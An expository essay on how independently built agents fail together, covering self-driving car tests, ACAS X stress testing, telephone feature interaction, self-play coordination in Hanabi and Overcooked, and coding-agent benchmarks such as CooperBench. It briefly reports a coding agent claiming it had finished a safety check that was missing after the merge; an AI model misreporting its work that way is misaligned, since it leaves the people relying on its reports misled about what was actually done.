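Even RSS leaves out some precautions because they would be impractical. At 30 metres per second, a car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop. If a stationary car might be hidden just in front of the vehicle ahead, the follower would have to leave 45 metres, and motorway drivers commonly leave much less. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore let the follower assume that the vehicle ahead is keeping its own safe distance. This is true if everyone complies, but if the vehicle ahead has been careless and swerves at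 the last moment, the follower may hit the stationary car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would then be clearly responsible.

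## Why testing agents separately misses these failures

Two cars can each meet a standard such as IEEE 2846 and still collide, because their makers chose different values for the assumptions it covers. A maker that tests only its own car won't find this conflict, however long it tests. Joint tests can find it, but they may take a long time because the dangerous combination is rare.

### How often two odd moments coincide

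Skynet switched to blockage recovery ten times in the six hours of the 2007 race. Fletcher and colleagues don't give the length of each episode, so suppose that each lasted one minute. Skynet then spent 10 of its 360 minutes, or 2.8%, in recovery. Suppose also that another maker's car is vulnerable 5% of the time, meaning that at those moments it could cope with an ordinary car but not with one in recovery. If the two conditions are independent, the chance that a meeting combines them is:

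1/36 × 1/20 = 1/720

At five meetings an hour, that is one such meeting every 144 hours, and not all of them would end in contact. Testing each agent alone would produce none, however long the tests ran. Skynet's team would log many recoveries, all harmless. The other team would log nothing unusual, because parked cars and human drivers rarely reverse out of an empty junction.

If these meetings come at random, a joint test of *T* hours misses them all with probability e^(−T/144). The two teams would have to drive together for about 430 hours to have a 95% chance of at least one. Covering all 55 pairs from the race would take nearly 24,000 hours, and repeating one car's ten pairs after a software change would take about 4,300. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) report in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* that over 80 manufacturers are testing such vehicles in the United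 States, which makes more than 3,160 possible pairs.

The weakest assumption here is that the two conditions occur independently, since a difficult place can disrupt both cars at once. Suppose both conditions occur only in difficult places, where a tenth of all meetings happen. Their average rates over the whole course are still 2.8% and 5%, but their rates in those places are 28% and 50%. The chance that both occur at a given meeting becomes 0.1 × 0.278 × 0.5, or one in 72, and the expected wait falls from 144 hours to about 14.

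The road layout at Main Circuit caused trouble for both Skynet and Talos. If cars got into trouble independently, Skynet would have had only about a 4% chance of meeting a vulnerable car while in recovery during the race. It did meet one, which hints at clustering, but one event and a guessed 5% are weak evidence. A stuck car also collects traffic behind it, so it probably meets more cars while stuck than at other times. Clustering can lower the rate too, if the two cars have trouble in different places.

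### Recorded traffic that can't react

The cheapest test is to replay recorded traffic. A tester takes the logged movements of real cars, replaces one car with the software under test, and checks the software's decisions. This works well for finding perception errors and checking whether a software change has fixed a known failure.

But the recorded cars repeat the same movements whatever the tested car does. If the log from Main Circuit were replayed with a version of Talos that brakes a second earlier, the recorded Skynet would still set off at the same moment and follow the same path, although the real one might have detected Talos and stopped. From the first changed decision onwards, the recording no longer shows how the other car would have behaved. It also can't reveal a clash with a recovery mode that never came on during the recording.

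Tests with scripted cars have the same weakness. In an example from Cavaleri and colleagues, a self-driving car avoids a scripted one. When self-driving software controls both cars and their starting points and destinations stay the same, they collide because each keeps adjusting to the other.

### The Autoware assessment

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, against both scripted and reacting traffic.

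The scripted part used 14 scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing the road. The other road users followed a set course and did not respond to Autoware. Starting conditions were based on recorded driving, including 11,701 real cut-ins for the cut-in scenario. Autoware drove each of the 723 cases three times, and a collision in any run failed the whole scenario. It passed 6 of the 14 scenarios.

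Three of the situations appear twice in the results, with the duty to give way on opposite sides:

| Situation | Cases failed when Autoware had to give way | Cases failed when the other car had to |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn at a junction | 0 of 53 | 21 of 57 |
| Right turn at a junction | 11 of 37 | 39 of 72 |
| Entering a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 55 of 74 |

The cases may not be equally hard, but in all three situations Autoware did worse when it had priority.

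The self-driving software Autoware drove about 3,500 simulated laps of the University of Michigan's test track, among simulated drivers who reacted to it and occasionally failed to notice what was around them. Such lapses rarely cause a crash, so the simulator made dangerous manoeuvres more frequent and gave each resulting crash less weight to correct for this. If a manoeuvre occurs 1,000 times as often as in real traffic, a crash that follows from it counts as a thousandth of a crash. Autoware's estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers.

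When Autoware had the right of way, it did not slow down early for aggressive drivers coming from a lower-priority lane. It responded only once the other car was in its path, which caused several crashes, especially in roundabouts. Liu and colleagues find this behaviour understandable but too rigid. The other car modelled a careless human rather than another maker's reasonable design, so this isn't quite an assumption clash. But the test exposed an assumption about priority that would have stayed hidden if the other car had given way. A second copy of Autoware might well have done so, since Autoware gave way properly in all 40 cases where it entered a roundabout.

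Simulated traffic that reacts to the agent being tested is still built on the tester's own assumptions. Liu and colleagues used Michigan's crash records to set how often their simulated drivers' attention lapsed. The simulated drivers then crashed among themselves 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in the same records, so the match is weaker confirmation than it looks. Their model covers people who fail to look, but not a car that backs out of a clear junction because it detects an obstacle that isn't there, and a tester who has never thought of such a car won't add one.

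The assessment also left out some of the behaviour that matters most to other makers. Autoware received the exact positions of all objects, so its sensors could not produce phantom objects. In one small roundabout, it got stuck after another car edged in, but only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. Its developers fixed the error after Liu and colleagues reported it. The crash rate excludes runs in which the car got stuck. That is reasonable for measuring how well a car drives, but other makers are least likely to have designed their software for a stuck car.

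### Searching for failures

A program can search for a rare combination instead of waiting for it. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, did this with prototypes of ACAS X, which the aviation standards body RTCA has since accepted as the successor to TCAS. A search goes like this:

1. The simulator places the aircraft on courses likely to bring them close together. Until an advisory comes, the pilots turn, climb and descend at random, in the way real pilots do.
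2. The search program chooses the random numbers behind the pilots' actions, step by step, for up to 50 steps.
3. It scores the result. Unlikely actions lower the score, and a near-collision, defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, raises it by a large amount. Without a near-collision, the score drops by the closest distance between the aircraft.
4. It repeats this up to 2,000 times, spending more of its effort on openings that have scored well.

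The score is Σ log *p*(action), plus a fixed reward if there is a near-collision, or minus the miss distance if there isn't. Almost any system fails if the other aircraft behaves absurdly enough, so the first term penalizes unlikely actions. This makes the program look for the *most likely* way to fail.

The program found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Plain random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. These figures do not measure the risk of an actual flight, because the program deliberately searches for rare behaviour. On large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions than TCAS.

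Some of the failures came from timing. In one encounter, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond. By the time one pilot started the advised climb, he was below the other aircraft and climbing towards it.

The three-aircraft searches exposed a weakness in coordinating by pairs. Suppose A is to pass above B, B above C, and C above A. Each agreement makes sense for its own pair, but every aircraft has one instruction to go up and another to go down. Normally only one aircraft receives conflicting messages, and it stays level while the others go around it. In the encounters the searches found, all three received conflicting messages and got the same advisory, and they closed in without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of this very rare problem and were working on it for both TCAS and ACAS X.

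Failures that need three parties seem to be unusual in software generally. *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications* (2021) reports that it is exceedingly rare for such a failure to show no sign when the parties are tested in pairs. Testing the 55 pairs from the 2007 race instead of all 165 groups of three would therefore be a sensible way to save effort, though the aircraft case shows that it could miss a serious failure.

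Adaptive stress testing can't find failures that depend on behavior its simulator leaves out. The simulated pilots always obeyed an advisory after a delay of three or five seconds, so no search could have produced the Überlingen crew's continued descent. A search that finds no near-collision also doesn't prove that none is possible.

In addition, all the aircraft in an encounter carried the same system. Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS by running two parallel simulations, one with only ACAS X and the other with only TCAS. Across 2,700 starting encounters, they found 28 near-collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS. A search for the reverse found 39. The simulations never paired an ACAS X aircraft with a TCAS aircraft, although they could have, because the FAA had supplied both systems as compiled programs with identical inputs and outputs.

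### Several self-driving cars in one simulation

Researchers have begun to put several self-driving cars into one simulation. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for deadlocks by changing the cars' routes and starting times so that they reach the same spot at the same time. It works out from the outside which car is waiting for which, treating car A as waiting for car B if A has stopped and the path it was about to take conflicts with B's predicted path. A closed loop of waiting cars counts as a deadlock. The method found 188.2 deadlock scenarios on average, compared with 58.8 for the best alternative. Cheng and colleagues note that deadlocks can occur whether or not the cars communicate.

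EVITA, a program by Cavaleri and colleagues, favours scenarios that produce many kinds of interaction with as few cars as possible. It counts an interaction when a car markedly changes its planned path, probably because of another car, a traffic light or a sign. EVITA triggered a wider variety of interactions than DoppelTest, an earlier program for testing several cars together.

In both projects, however, all the self-driving cars in a scenario ran the same software. Cheng and colleagues tested the driving systems Roach and OpenCDA separately, and Cavaleri and colleagues did the same with Baidu's Apollo and a research planner called FrenetiX. Nobody appears to have published a trial in 2025 or 2026 that put rival makers' driving systems into one simulation.

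Testing agents together is difficult partly for technical reasons, such as Apollo and FrenetiX running in different simulators. Secrecy should be less of an obstacle than it seems. Although EVITA requires each car's planned path, the deadlock search requires only positions and speeds, and adaptive stress testing worked on compiled programs without their source code. Rival makers could supply compiled software if they agreed on a common interface.

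### Joint trials of real systems

A trial with real cars on a shared course includes each car's own sensors, bugs and recovery modes, even those nobody thought to simulate. The 2007 race was in effect such a trial, and it had seven incidents in six hours.

Six hours without a failure would have proved little, compared with the 430 hours estimated for a single pair. Real trials can't repeat an encounter exactly or safely run thousands of variations, and a software update can make their results out of date. Such trials are best for discovering *kinds* of failure, which testers can then explore in simulation.

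Liu and colleagues combined simulation with track testing. They drove a real Lincoln running Autoware around an empty track while a computer surrounded it with virtual traffic that reacted to its movements. In one run, the Lincoln had a green light and hit a virtual car that had run a red light, causing no damage. Two makers could in principle put their cars in the same virtual street while each car drove on its own track. That would test the real vehicles' decisions and braking, but it would test their sensors only if the computer also fed them convincing images of the other car.

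### What telephone companies did about it

Telephone companies met this problem decades ago. From the 1960s, computer-controlled exchanges let them add features such as call forwarding to the basic service. *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) reports that they usually developed and tested each feature in isolation. Some features that worked alone then failed in combination. Suppose Alice's phone blocks her outgoing calls to Carol, and Bob forwards his incoming calls to Carol when he is busy. If Alice calls Bob while he is busy, either she reaches Carol despite the block or Bob's forwarding fails.

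*FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) gives examples closer to an assumption clash. A conference server calls Alice, whose Find Me feature plays a message asking the caller to wait. The server treats the voice as a person answering, asks for a PIN and hangs up before Alice can pick up. In another example, Alice and Bob both use a feature that waits until both phones are free, rings its own subscriber and then calls the other person. Their attempts to call each other keep colliding because both features retry after the same interval.

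Such interactions were common. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) examined eight popular features. Of the 28 possible pairs, 20 had specified interactions, 37 in all. Not all of these were harmful, since Zave stresses that some interactions are useful, but testing one feature alone would not cover any of them.

The industry responded with shared methods. Bellcore, a research company that served US telephone companies, specified how certain features had to interact, and makers of switching equipment did the same for their own products. The European project EURESCOM P509 proposed that engineers first filter out feature combinations unlikely to interact, then examine the rest closely and resolve any problems.

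Researchers also held contests. According to *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000), six contestants entered the 1998 contest. The organisers published ten features in February and added two in July, which raised the number of pairs from 45 to 66. *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking* (1999) describes the "Best Tool" winner, which combined ordinary testing with model checking, a way of examining every state that a model of the system can reach.

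It's hard to tell how much these efforts helped. Calder and colleagues report that the contests turned up unexpected interactions, but that most studies had tried their methods only on interactions that were already known. The papers on development processes reported no experiments. Companies were reluctant to discuss their methods, so some may have had more success than the published record shows.

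Then governments opened the telephone market to competition, and rival providers kept the details of their services private, so engineers could no longer analyse two rivals' features together before release. Calder and colleagues conclude that only methods that work during a call, without detailed knowledge of the features, can handle interactions between rivals' features. In one such method, a program in the network steps in when two features try to handle the same event.

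Many of these methods end the call when they detect a conflict. Calder and colleagues consider this defensible because a single call is very cheap. Carmakers have no comparably harmless option, because a car that stops in the middle of a junction becomes an obstacle for everyone else, as Skynet did.

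## Agents trained with copies of themselves meeting strangers

The engineers behind Talos, Skynet and TCAS chose their assumptions about other agents, even if they didn't always write them down. Many newer agents learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries actions and adjusts itself towards those that earn more reward. When the task involves other agents, the easiest practice partner to provide is a copy of the agent itself. Training this way is called *self-play*, and it can build in the assumption that everyone else behaves like the agent, even though no engineer chose that assumption.

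The assumption does little harm in competitive games such as chess and Go, where self-play has produced superhuman players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows why with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent expects its opponent to play well and plans for 3 points, but gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent counts on its partner to help earn a shared reward of 8, but the partner does something else and they get 1.

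### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. They score only if they choose the same lever. A match on any of the first nine scores 1.0, and a match on the tenth scores 0.9.

Two copies trained together settle on one of the nine levers that score 1.0 when both agents choose the same one, because that is the highest score available. Chance events early in training determine which lever they settle on. If two agents from separate training runs then meet, they match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. If both had chosen the odd lever, they would have scored 0.9 every time. The odd lever would be the better choice for strangers even if it scored only 0.12, but self-play never settles on it because copies score higher by matching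 on a 1.0 lever.

Choosing a particular 1.0 lever is a convention, like driving on the right. Neither agent made a mistake by the standards of its training, and a designer who tested either one with its usual partner would measure a perfect score.

### Shuffling the labels

Hu and colleagues' remedy, *other-play*, stops agents from relying on arbitrary choices. It works like this:

1. The designer lists the ways of relabelling the game that leave it unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the ways of shuffling the nine identical levers.
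2. At the start of each training game, the program picks a shuffle at random and applies it to what one copy observes and does.
3. The copies play. If both choose "lever 3", they now pull the same real lever only one time in nine.
4. The program adjusts the agent to raise its average score over many shuffles. The 0.9 lever wins because no shuffle moves it.

Self-play maximises the score J(π¹, π²) of a pair of strategies π¹ and π². Other-play instead maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over random relabellings φ.

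Hu and colleagues had independent designers in mind, such as several firms building driverless cars. The firms would have to agree on a way of training, but not on a convention. They need that agreement because an other-play agent that meets a self-play agent in the lever game scores nothing, since the other-play agent always pulls the odd lever and the self-play agent never does. That is worse than the 0.11 that two self-play agents average.

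The method can also discard conventions that are worth keeping. If the designer of a driving program treats left and right as interchangeable, the program can't learn to keep right, although every other driver already does. Shuffling makes sense only where strangers have nothing in common that could help them coordinate. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) instead train agents to focus on the same conspicuous objects in a scene, much as two people who lose each other in a station might both head for the clock. They report that these agents coordinate better with unknown partners than agents trained with methods that only remove arbitrary conventions.

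### Hanabi scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They build five stacks of cards, one per colour, for a maximum of 25 points. Players can use a limited supply of hints to tell a partner which of that partner's cards have a certain colour or rank. Partners who know each other can give a hint extra meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes one such trick, in which "blue" might mean "play your leftmost card".

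Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, varying the neural network and the random starting point. They then paired each agent with the others trained by the same method:

| Training method | Score with own training partner | Score with a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with shuffled colours | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
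| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents' scores with their own partners are almost identical, so testing each pair alone would have shown no difference between the methods. In one pairing, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it as "play your second".

The prediction task, which doesn't involve shuffling, helped slightly more than shuffling did. It trained agents to predict whether a card was playable, and so to act on what the cards were instead of on a private code. The score of 2.52 therefore applies to one training method, not to self-play in general.

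Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents from other runs of the same code, so that score was a poor guide to how well it would play with people. Researchers still rely heavily on such pairings of agents. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check the resulting rankings against real people, and describes a planned study with 100 participants to do so.

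Shuffling colours also leaves some conventions untouched. An agent can still use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and Hu and colleagues found one that did. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes two sensible conventions, one that mostly uses rank hints to mean "play this" and one that uses colour hints. Other-play tends to produce the rank convention. To get the colour convention, the researchers had to give the agent extra reward for every colour hint. Training may therefore push separate designers' agents towards the same convention, but a designer who rewards something slightly different can end up with another.

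Until recently, nearly all such tests used a single version of the code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, built 22 versions of other-play for another cooperative game, Yokai, changing details such as the network and the learning schedule. They kept the 11 versions that played competently. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 points together, not meaningfully different from the 4.89 averaged by separately trained agents from the same version. This result is encouraging for firms that agree on a method but write their own code. However, one team wrote all the versions, and they all used the same method in the same game.

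### Overcooked with human partners

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for 20 points. The researchers used five kitchens with different problems, such as narrow passages or a counter that separated the cooks.

The researchers recorded pairs of people playing, collecting about 16 usable games per kitchen, and split the recordings in two. They trained a program on each half to imitate its players. They used one imitation as a practice partner for a new agent and kept the other for testing. Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the test imitation. The agent that had practised with an imitated human did better with the test imitation than the self-play agents did.

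Then 60 people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with an imitated human scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against plain self-play).

In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go round in one particular direction. They kept colliding with people going the other way until the person gave in. In another kitchen, an agent that always used the top pot waited for its human partner to deliver soup from it while the person was filling the bottom one.

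The effect was weaker with real people than with the imitation, probably because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them. If two machines had opposite habits and could not adapt, neither would give way, so the experiment may understate the problem for machines that meet each other.

### Training against varied partners

Carroll and colleagues also tried training a population of agents together, and this did no better with people than plain self-play. A crowd of partners doesn't help much if they all end up playing the same way. Later methods make the partners differ on purpose. A typical procedure is:

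1. Train one agent by self-play.
2. Train another to score well with its own copy but badly with the first agent, which pushes it towards a different convention.
3. Repeat until there is a pool of conventions.
4. Train the final agent to do well with every member of the pool.

An agent rewarded for scoring badly with others could learn to sabotage them, so the reward has to be designed to discourage this. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested a refined version called CoMeDi in the ring-shaped kitchen. People paired with an expert human partner averaged 3.25, and CoMeDi was the only agent tested that beat that average (p = 0.045).

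The pool can still leave out behaviour that matters. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup, so every agent in the pool makes onion soup. When a person who prefers tomatoes starts a tomato soup, the trained agent spoils it with an onion. Drawing the pool from agents that play well excludes anyone who plays oddly for a reason. Similarly, a pool of competent driving programs would leave out a car that behaves as Skynet did in its recovery mode.

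Carroll and colleagues suspected that practice in many different kitchens might force agents to learn more general habits. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the partners and the kitchens. Its agents outperformed agents trained with earlier methods when paired with other agents and with imitations of people. The paper also includes a study with 73 human players.

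### Working out the partner's type during play

An agent can also learn several responses and choose among them once it has observed its partner. Suppose that in the ring-shaped kitchen, half the partners go clockwise 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time. After one clockwise move, the chance that the partner is the clockwise type is 90%. After two, it is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%, and the agent can safely go in the partner's direction. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) presents a recent method of this kind.

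The calculation assumes that the partner is one of the known types. A partner that picks a direction at random has a one-in-eight chance of going clockwise three times in a row, and the agent would then be 99.9% sure, wrongly, that the partner has a habit of going clockwise. If both agents adapt, they may also switch at the same moment and clash again.

Observation takes time too. A cook can bump into a partner a few times while learning how it behaves, but Skynet tracked Talos for only half a second before losing it. A message could provide the same information at once if both cars were equipped for it. Otherwise, observation suits long encounters, such as a standoff in a narrow street, better than sudden ones at a junction.

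### Driving policies trained on copies

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* that self-play can work for training a driver, despite its problems in Hanabi and Overcooked. The Apple researchers built a simulator called Gigaflow to train a driving *policy*, the learned rule that turns what a car senses into steering and acceleration. One network controlled every road user over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, and it learned without any human driving data.

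They then tested the policy on three outside benchmarks without further training, against the best earlier systems:

| Benchmark | Gigaflow score | Best earlier score | What controlled the other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (longest routes) | 92 | 83 | Hand-written rules, with scripted events |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 | A car-following formula, along lane centres |
| Waymax | 99.16 | 94.3 | A car-following formula, along paths taken by human drivers |

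This is good evidence against general pessimism about self-play. The policy had never encountered cars that followed these rules, yet it drove among them better than systems built for each benchmark. Coordinating with strangers may be easier in driving than in Hanabi, because a car's position and speed are visible and mean the same thing to everyone.

The training also, in effect, combined self-play with varied partners, so the cars were much less alike than "copies" suggests. They shared a network but differed in size, goals, and how much weight they gave to avoiding collisions and obeying red lights. Each car could observe its neighbours' sizes but not their goals or driving styles. Up to 5% of the cars occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues wanted a driver that could stay safe without other people's cooperation.

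However, none of the three benchmarks contained another learned driver. Rule-based cars are unfamiliar to the policy, but their behaviour is fairly simple. The policy's best-known result, more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, comes from traffic made up entirely of its own copies with their settings tuned for safety, so it measures how safely the copies drive with each other. All the tests took place in simulation.

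Some of the remaining failures also look like clashes between different designs. Gridlocks made up a third of the policy's infractions in CARLA, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute them to the benchmark's own traffic. In Waymax, they judged only five of 187 collisions to be avoidable and the policy's fault, and attributed about 104 to unavoidable behaviour by the rule-based cars, such as swerving into the policy's car. Those 104 could still involve clashing assumptions, even if the blame is fairly assigned, but 104 collisions in 44,097 scenarios is a low rate.

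### Private rules of the road

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build on Gigaflow in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, training policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with networks a tenth of the size. Their policies scored about 30 on the standard CARLA routes, against Gigaflow's 93, mostly because of wrong turns and errors at traffic lights and stop signs. The better policy collided with other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow's did, but it sometimes got stuck. When it pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, both cars braked and neither moved to clear the road. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation.

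They also set up 63 encounters between two copies, one on a main road and one on a side road with a line where it should give way. The copies never collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time, and hiding the line changed who yielded in only one encounter. The training had not rewarded giving way at the line, so the copies had worked out their own order for who goes first.

That order could be dangerous with a stranger, though it is harmless among copies. Suppose policies from two makers each decide who yields, independently of each other but with the same 59–41 split. Both cars would then go in 24% of encounters (0.41 × 0.59), and both would wait in another 24%. The real figures would probably be much lower, since both policies would react to who arrived first and could brake on the way. But testing either policy against itself would show zero collisions, however often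 the two policies would collide with each other.

A small amount of recorded human driving seems to help. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained a program to imitate recorded drivers, then penalised the self-play policy for straying too far from it. In test scenarios with replayed human traffic, using 30 minutes of recordings reduced the rate of collisions caused by the policy from 2.1% to 0.7%. Total collisions fell less, from 2.7% to 2.0%, partly because replayed cars can't react and sometimes drive into the policy's car. With only ten minutes of recordings, total collisions rose to 3.9%.

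Agents built by separate makers can share driving conventions if they learn from people with similar habits. Those habits differ between places, but an agent can learn some of the differences from a map. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) took a policy that imitated drivers in Boston, where traffic keeps right, and tested it in a simulated Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It reached its destination 42% of the time. After self-play on Singapore's map, with a penalty for straying from the Boston policy, it succeeded more than 90% of the time.

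Self-play may not be essential. *DriveZero* (2026) compared it with training a single car among recorded and rule-based traffic, and found that self-play had no consistent advantage across six tests. A developer could therefore avoid training a car only with copies of itself and lose little performance.

However, a policy trained among rule-based cars has not encountered another maker's learned policy either. Nobody seems to have published a table like the Hanabi one for driving policies from different makers, comparing each policy's results among its own copies with its results among the others.

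## Language-model agents built by different developers

Language models from rival developers are much easier to test together than rival driving systems. Anyone can pay to use the models through public interfaces, connect them and read their conversation, so results for mixed pairs already exist. Unlike Talos and Skynet, agents built on these models can also ask each other what they are about to do.

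### Where these agents meet

Language-model agents built by different developers probably encounter each other most often in shared code. A programmer can set several coding agents to work on one project at once, and an open-source project may receive changes from agents that strangers run.

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 to compete with Meta's Muse. *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Dots work inside Slack and Microsoft Teams. Both products can access a user's emails, logins and calendar (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*). If one person's Dot emails a colleague to arrange a meeting and the colleague's Muse replies, two companies' agents are negotiating, possibly without either user knowing.

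Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, point out that customers already have shopping agents and companies already have customer-service agents, but that the design of each implicitly assumes a human on the other side. That assumption fails when the two agents meet. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. A booking program that counts each reservation as a party likely to turn up would badly overestimate how many will come. A language model with access to a brokerage account would likewise trade in markets full of programs whose rules it can't see.

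There seems to be no well-documented case yet of harm from clashing assumptions between agents built by different developers. The closest report concerns agents within a single system. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an account by the company Prime Intellect in which an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol noticed unexpected changes to shared code, suspected interference by subagents, and gave its "research advisors" read-only instructions. The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, because personal agents are new and a duplicated order, for example, looks like an ordinary mistake to whoever finds it.

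### Two coding agents in one codebase

Suppose agent A renames a field in a program's interface from "user_id" to "account_id", while agent B writes a new screen that reads "user_id". They edit different files, so the version-control software merges their work without reporting a conflict. The new screen doesn't work, even though B's code was correct for the codebase B started from.

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats a case like this as a scheduling problem. A planner assigns the agents separate parts of the code and merges agent A's renaming before any work that depends on it. This requires accurate descriptions of the code each job will touch, and the agents must stay within those descriptions.

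Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, measured how well coding agents manage without a planner. They wrote 199 small features for 12 open-source libraries, averaging about 52 changed lines each, and combined them into 652 pairs. The features in a pair could coexist, but they usually touched the same code. A test ran like this:

1. Two agents each received one feature and a separate copy of the code. Neither could see the other's feature or edits.
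2. They worked at the same time, with up to 100 actions each, and could message each other whenever they liked.
3. Software merged their changes, with help from a small model that cleared up trivial conflicts such as formatting.
4. The pair succeeded only if the merged code passed the tests for both features.

For comparison, a single agent had to write both features. Every pair consisted of two copies of one model, so these results from January 2026 don't involve mixed developers:

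| Model | One agent writing both features | Two copies writing one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% |

On a subset of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each pair of agents had the same independent risk of failure, a team of four, which has six pairs, would have succeeded only about 10% of the time (0.686⁶). The actual rate was higher, presumably because the failures were concentrated in the harder tasks.

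The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, which helped surprisingly little. With an ordinary merge, messages raised the success rate of GPT-5 pairs from 13.9% to 20.4%, because the agents told each other which lines they would edit. Once the merging software had resolved the simple conflicts, the success rate was 27.9% with or without messages. In one case, two agents divided the lines of a file without overlap but never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

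Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures by hand to find the causes. Wrong expectations caused 42% of them, with one agent clearly describing its work and the other carrying on as if that work weren't happening. In one case, an agent said it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner said where it would put the relevant code, but the first agent then wrote its part as if the partner's code would not exist. Another 32% came from broken or uncheckable promises, such as when an agent reported finishing a safety check that was missing after the merge. The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as when an agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no answer.

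The first of these examples differs from cases in which a message is missing. An incoming message in TCAS always removes one of the receiving unit's options, whereas a message in CooperBench only added text to the model's input. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the problem, because developers train models to distrust claims they can't check, and an agent can't check what its partner has done in a separate copy of the code. They did not test this hypothesis.

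In a revised version of their paper, presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks, while pairs of agents solved about three in ten under the same constraints. Even when each agent could write its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time. Splitting a job always makes it somewhat harder, even for people, but these results make it hard to blame the agents' failures on either the splitting or the difficulty of the code.

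Scores have risen considerably since January. In September 2026, Du and colleagues reported that their system, Relic, solved 371 of 469 CooperBench tasks, or 79.1%. They excluded another 183 tasks as broken; counting those as failures would lower the score to 57%. Broken tasks lower the scores of both single agents and pairs, so they don't explain the gap in the table. On 47 tasks with the same model throughout, a Relic pair solved 28, a single agent solved 26, and ordinary pairs did worse than the single agent.

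Relic's agents propose rules after something goes wrong, such as requiring a review whenever someone changes an interface. Once the team approves a rule, the software around the models applies it. Du and colleagues tested the rules on new agents working on a different project. The agents got 25.4% of the required behaviour right without the rules, 34.6% when they could read them, and 41.2% when the software also enforced them. But one operator ran all of these agents. Agents from two companies would need somebody with authority over both, such as the owner of the shared code, to enforce a rule.

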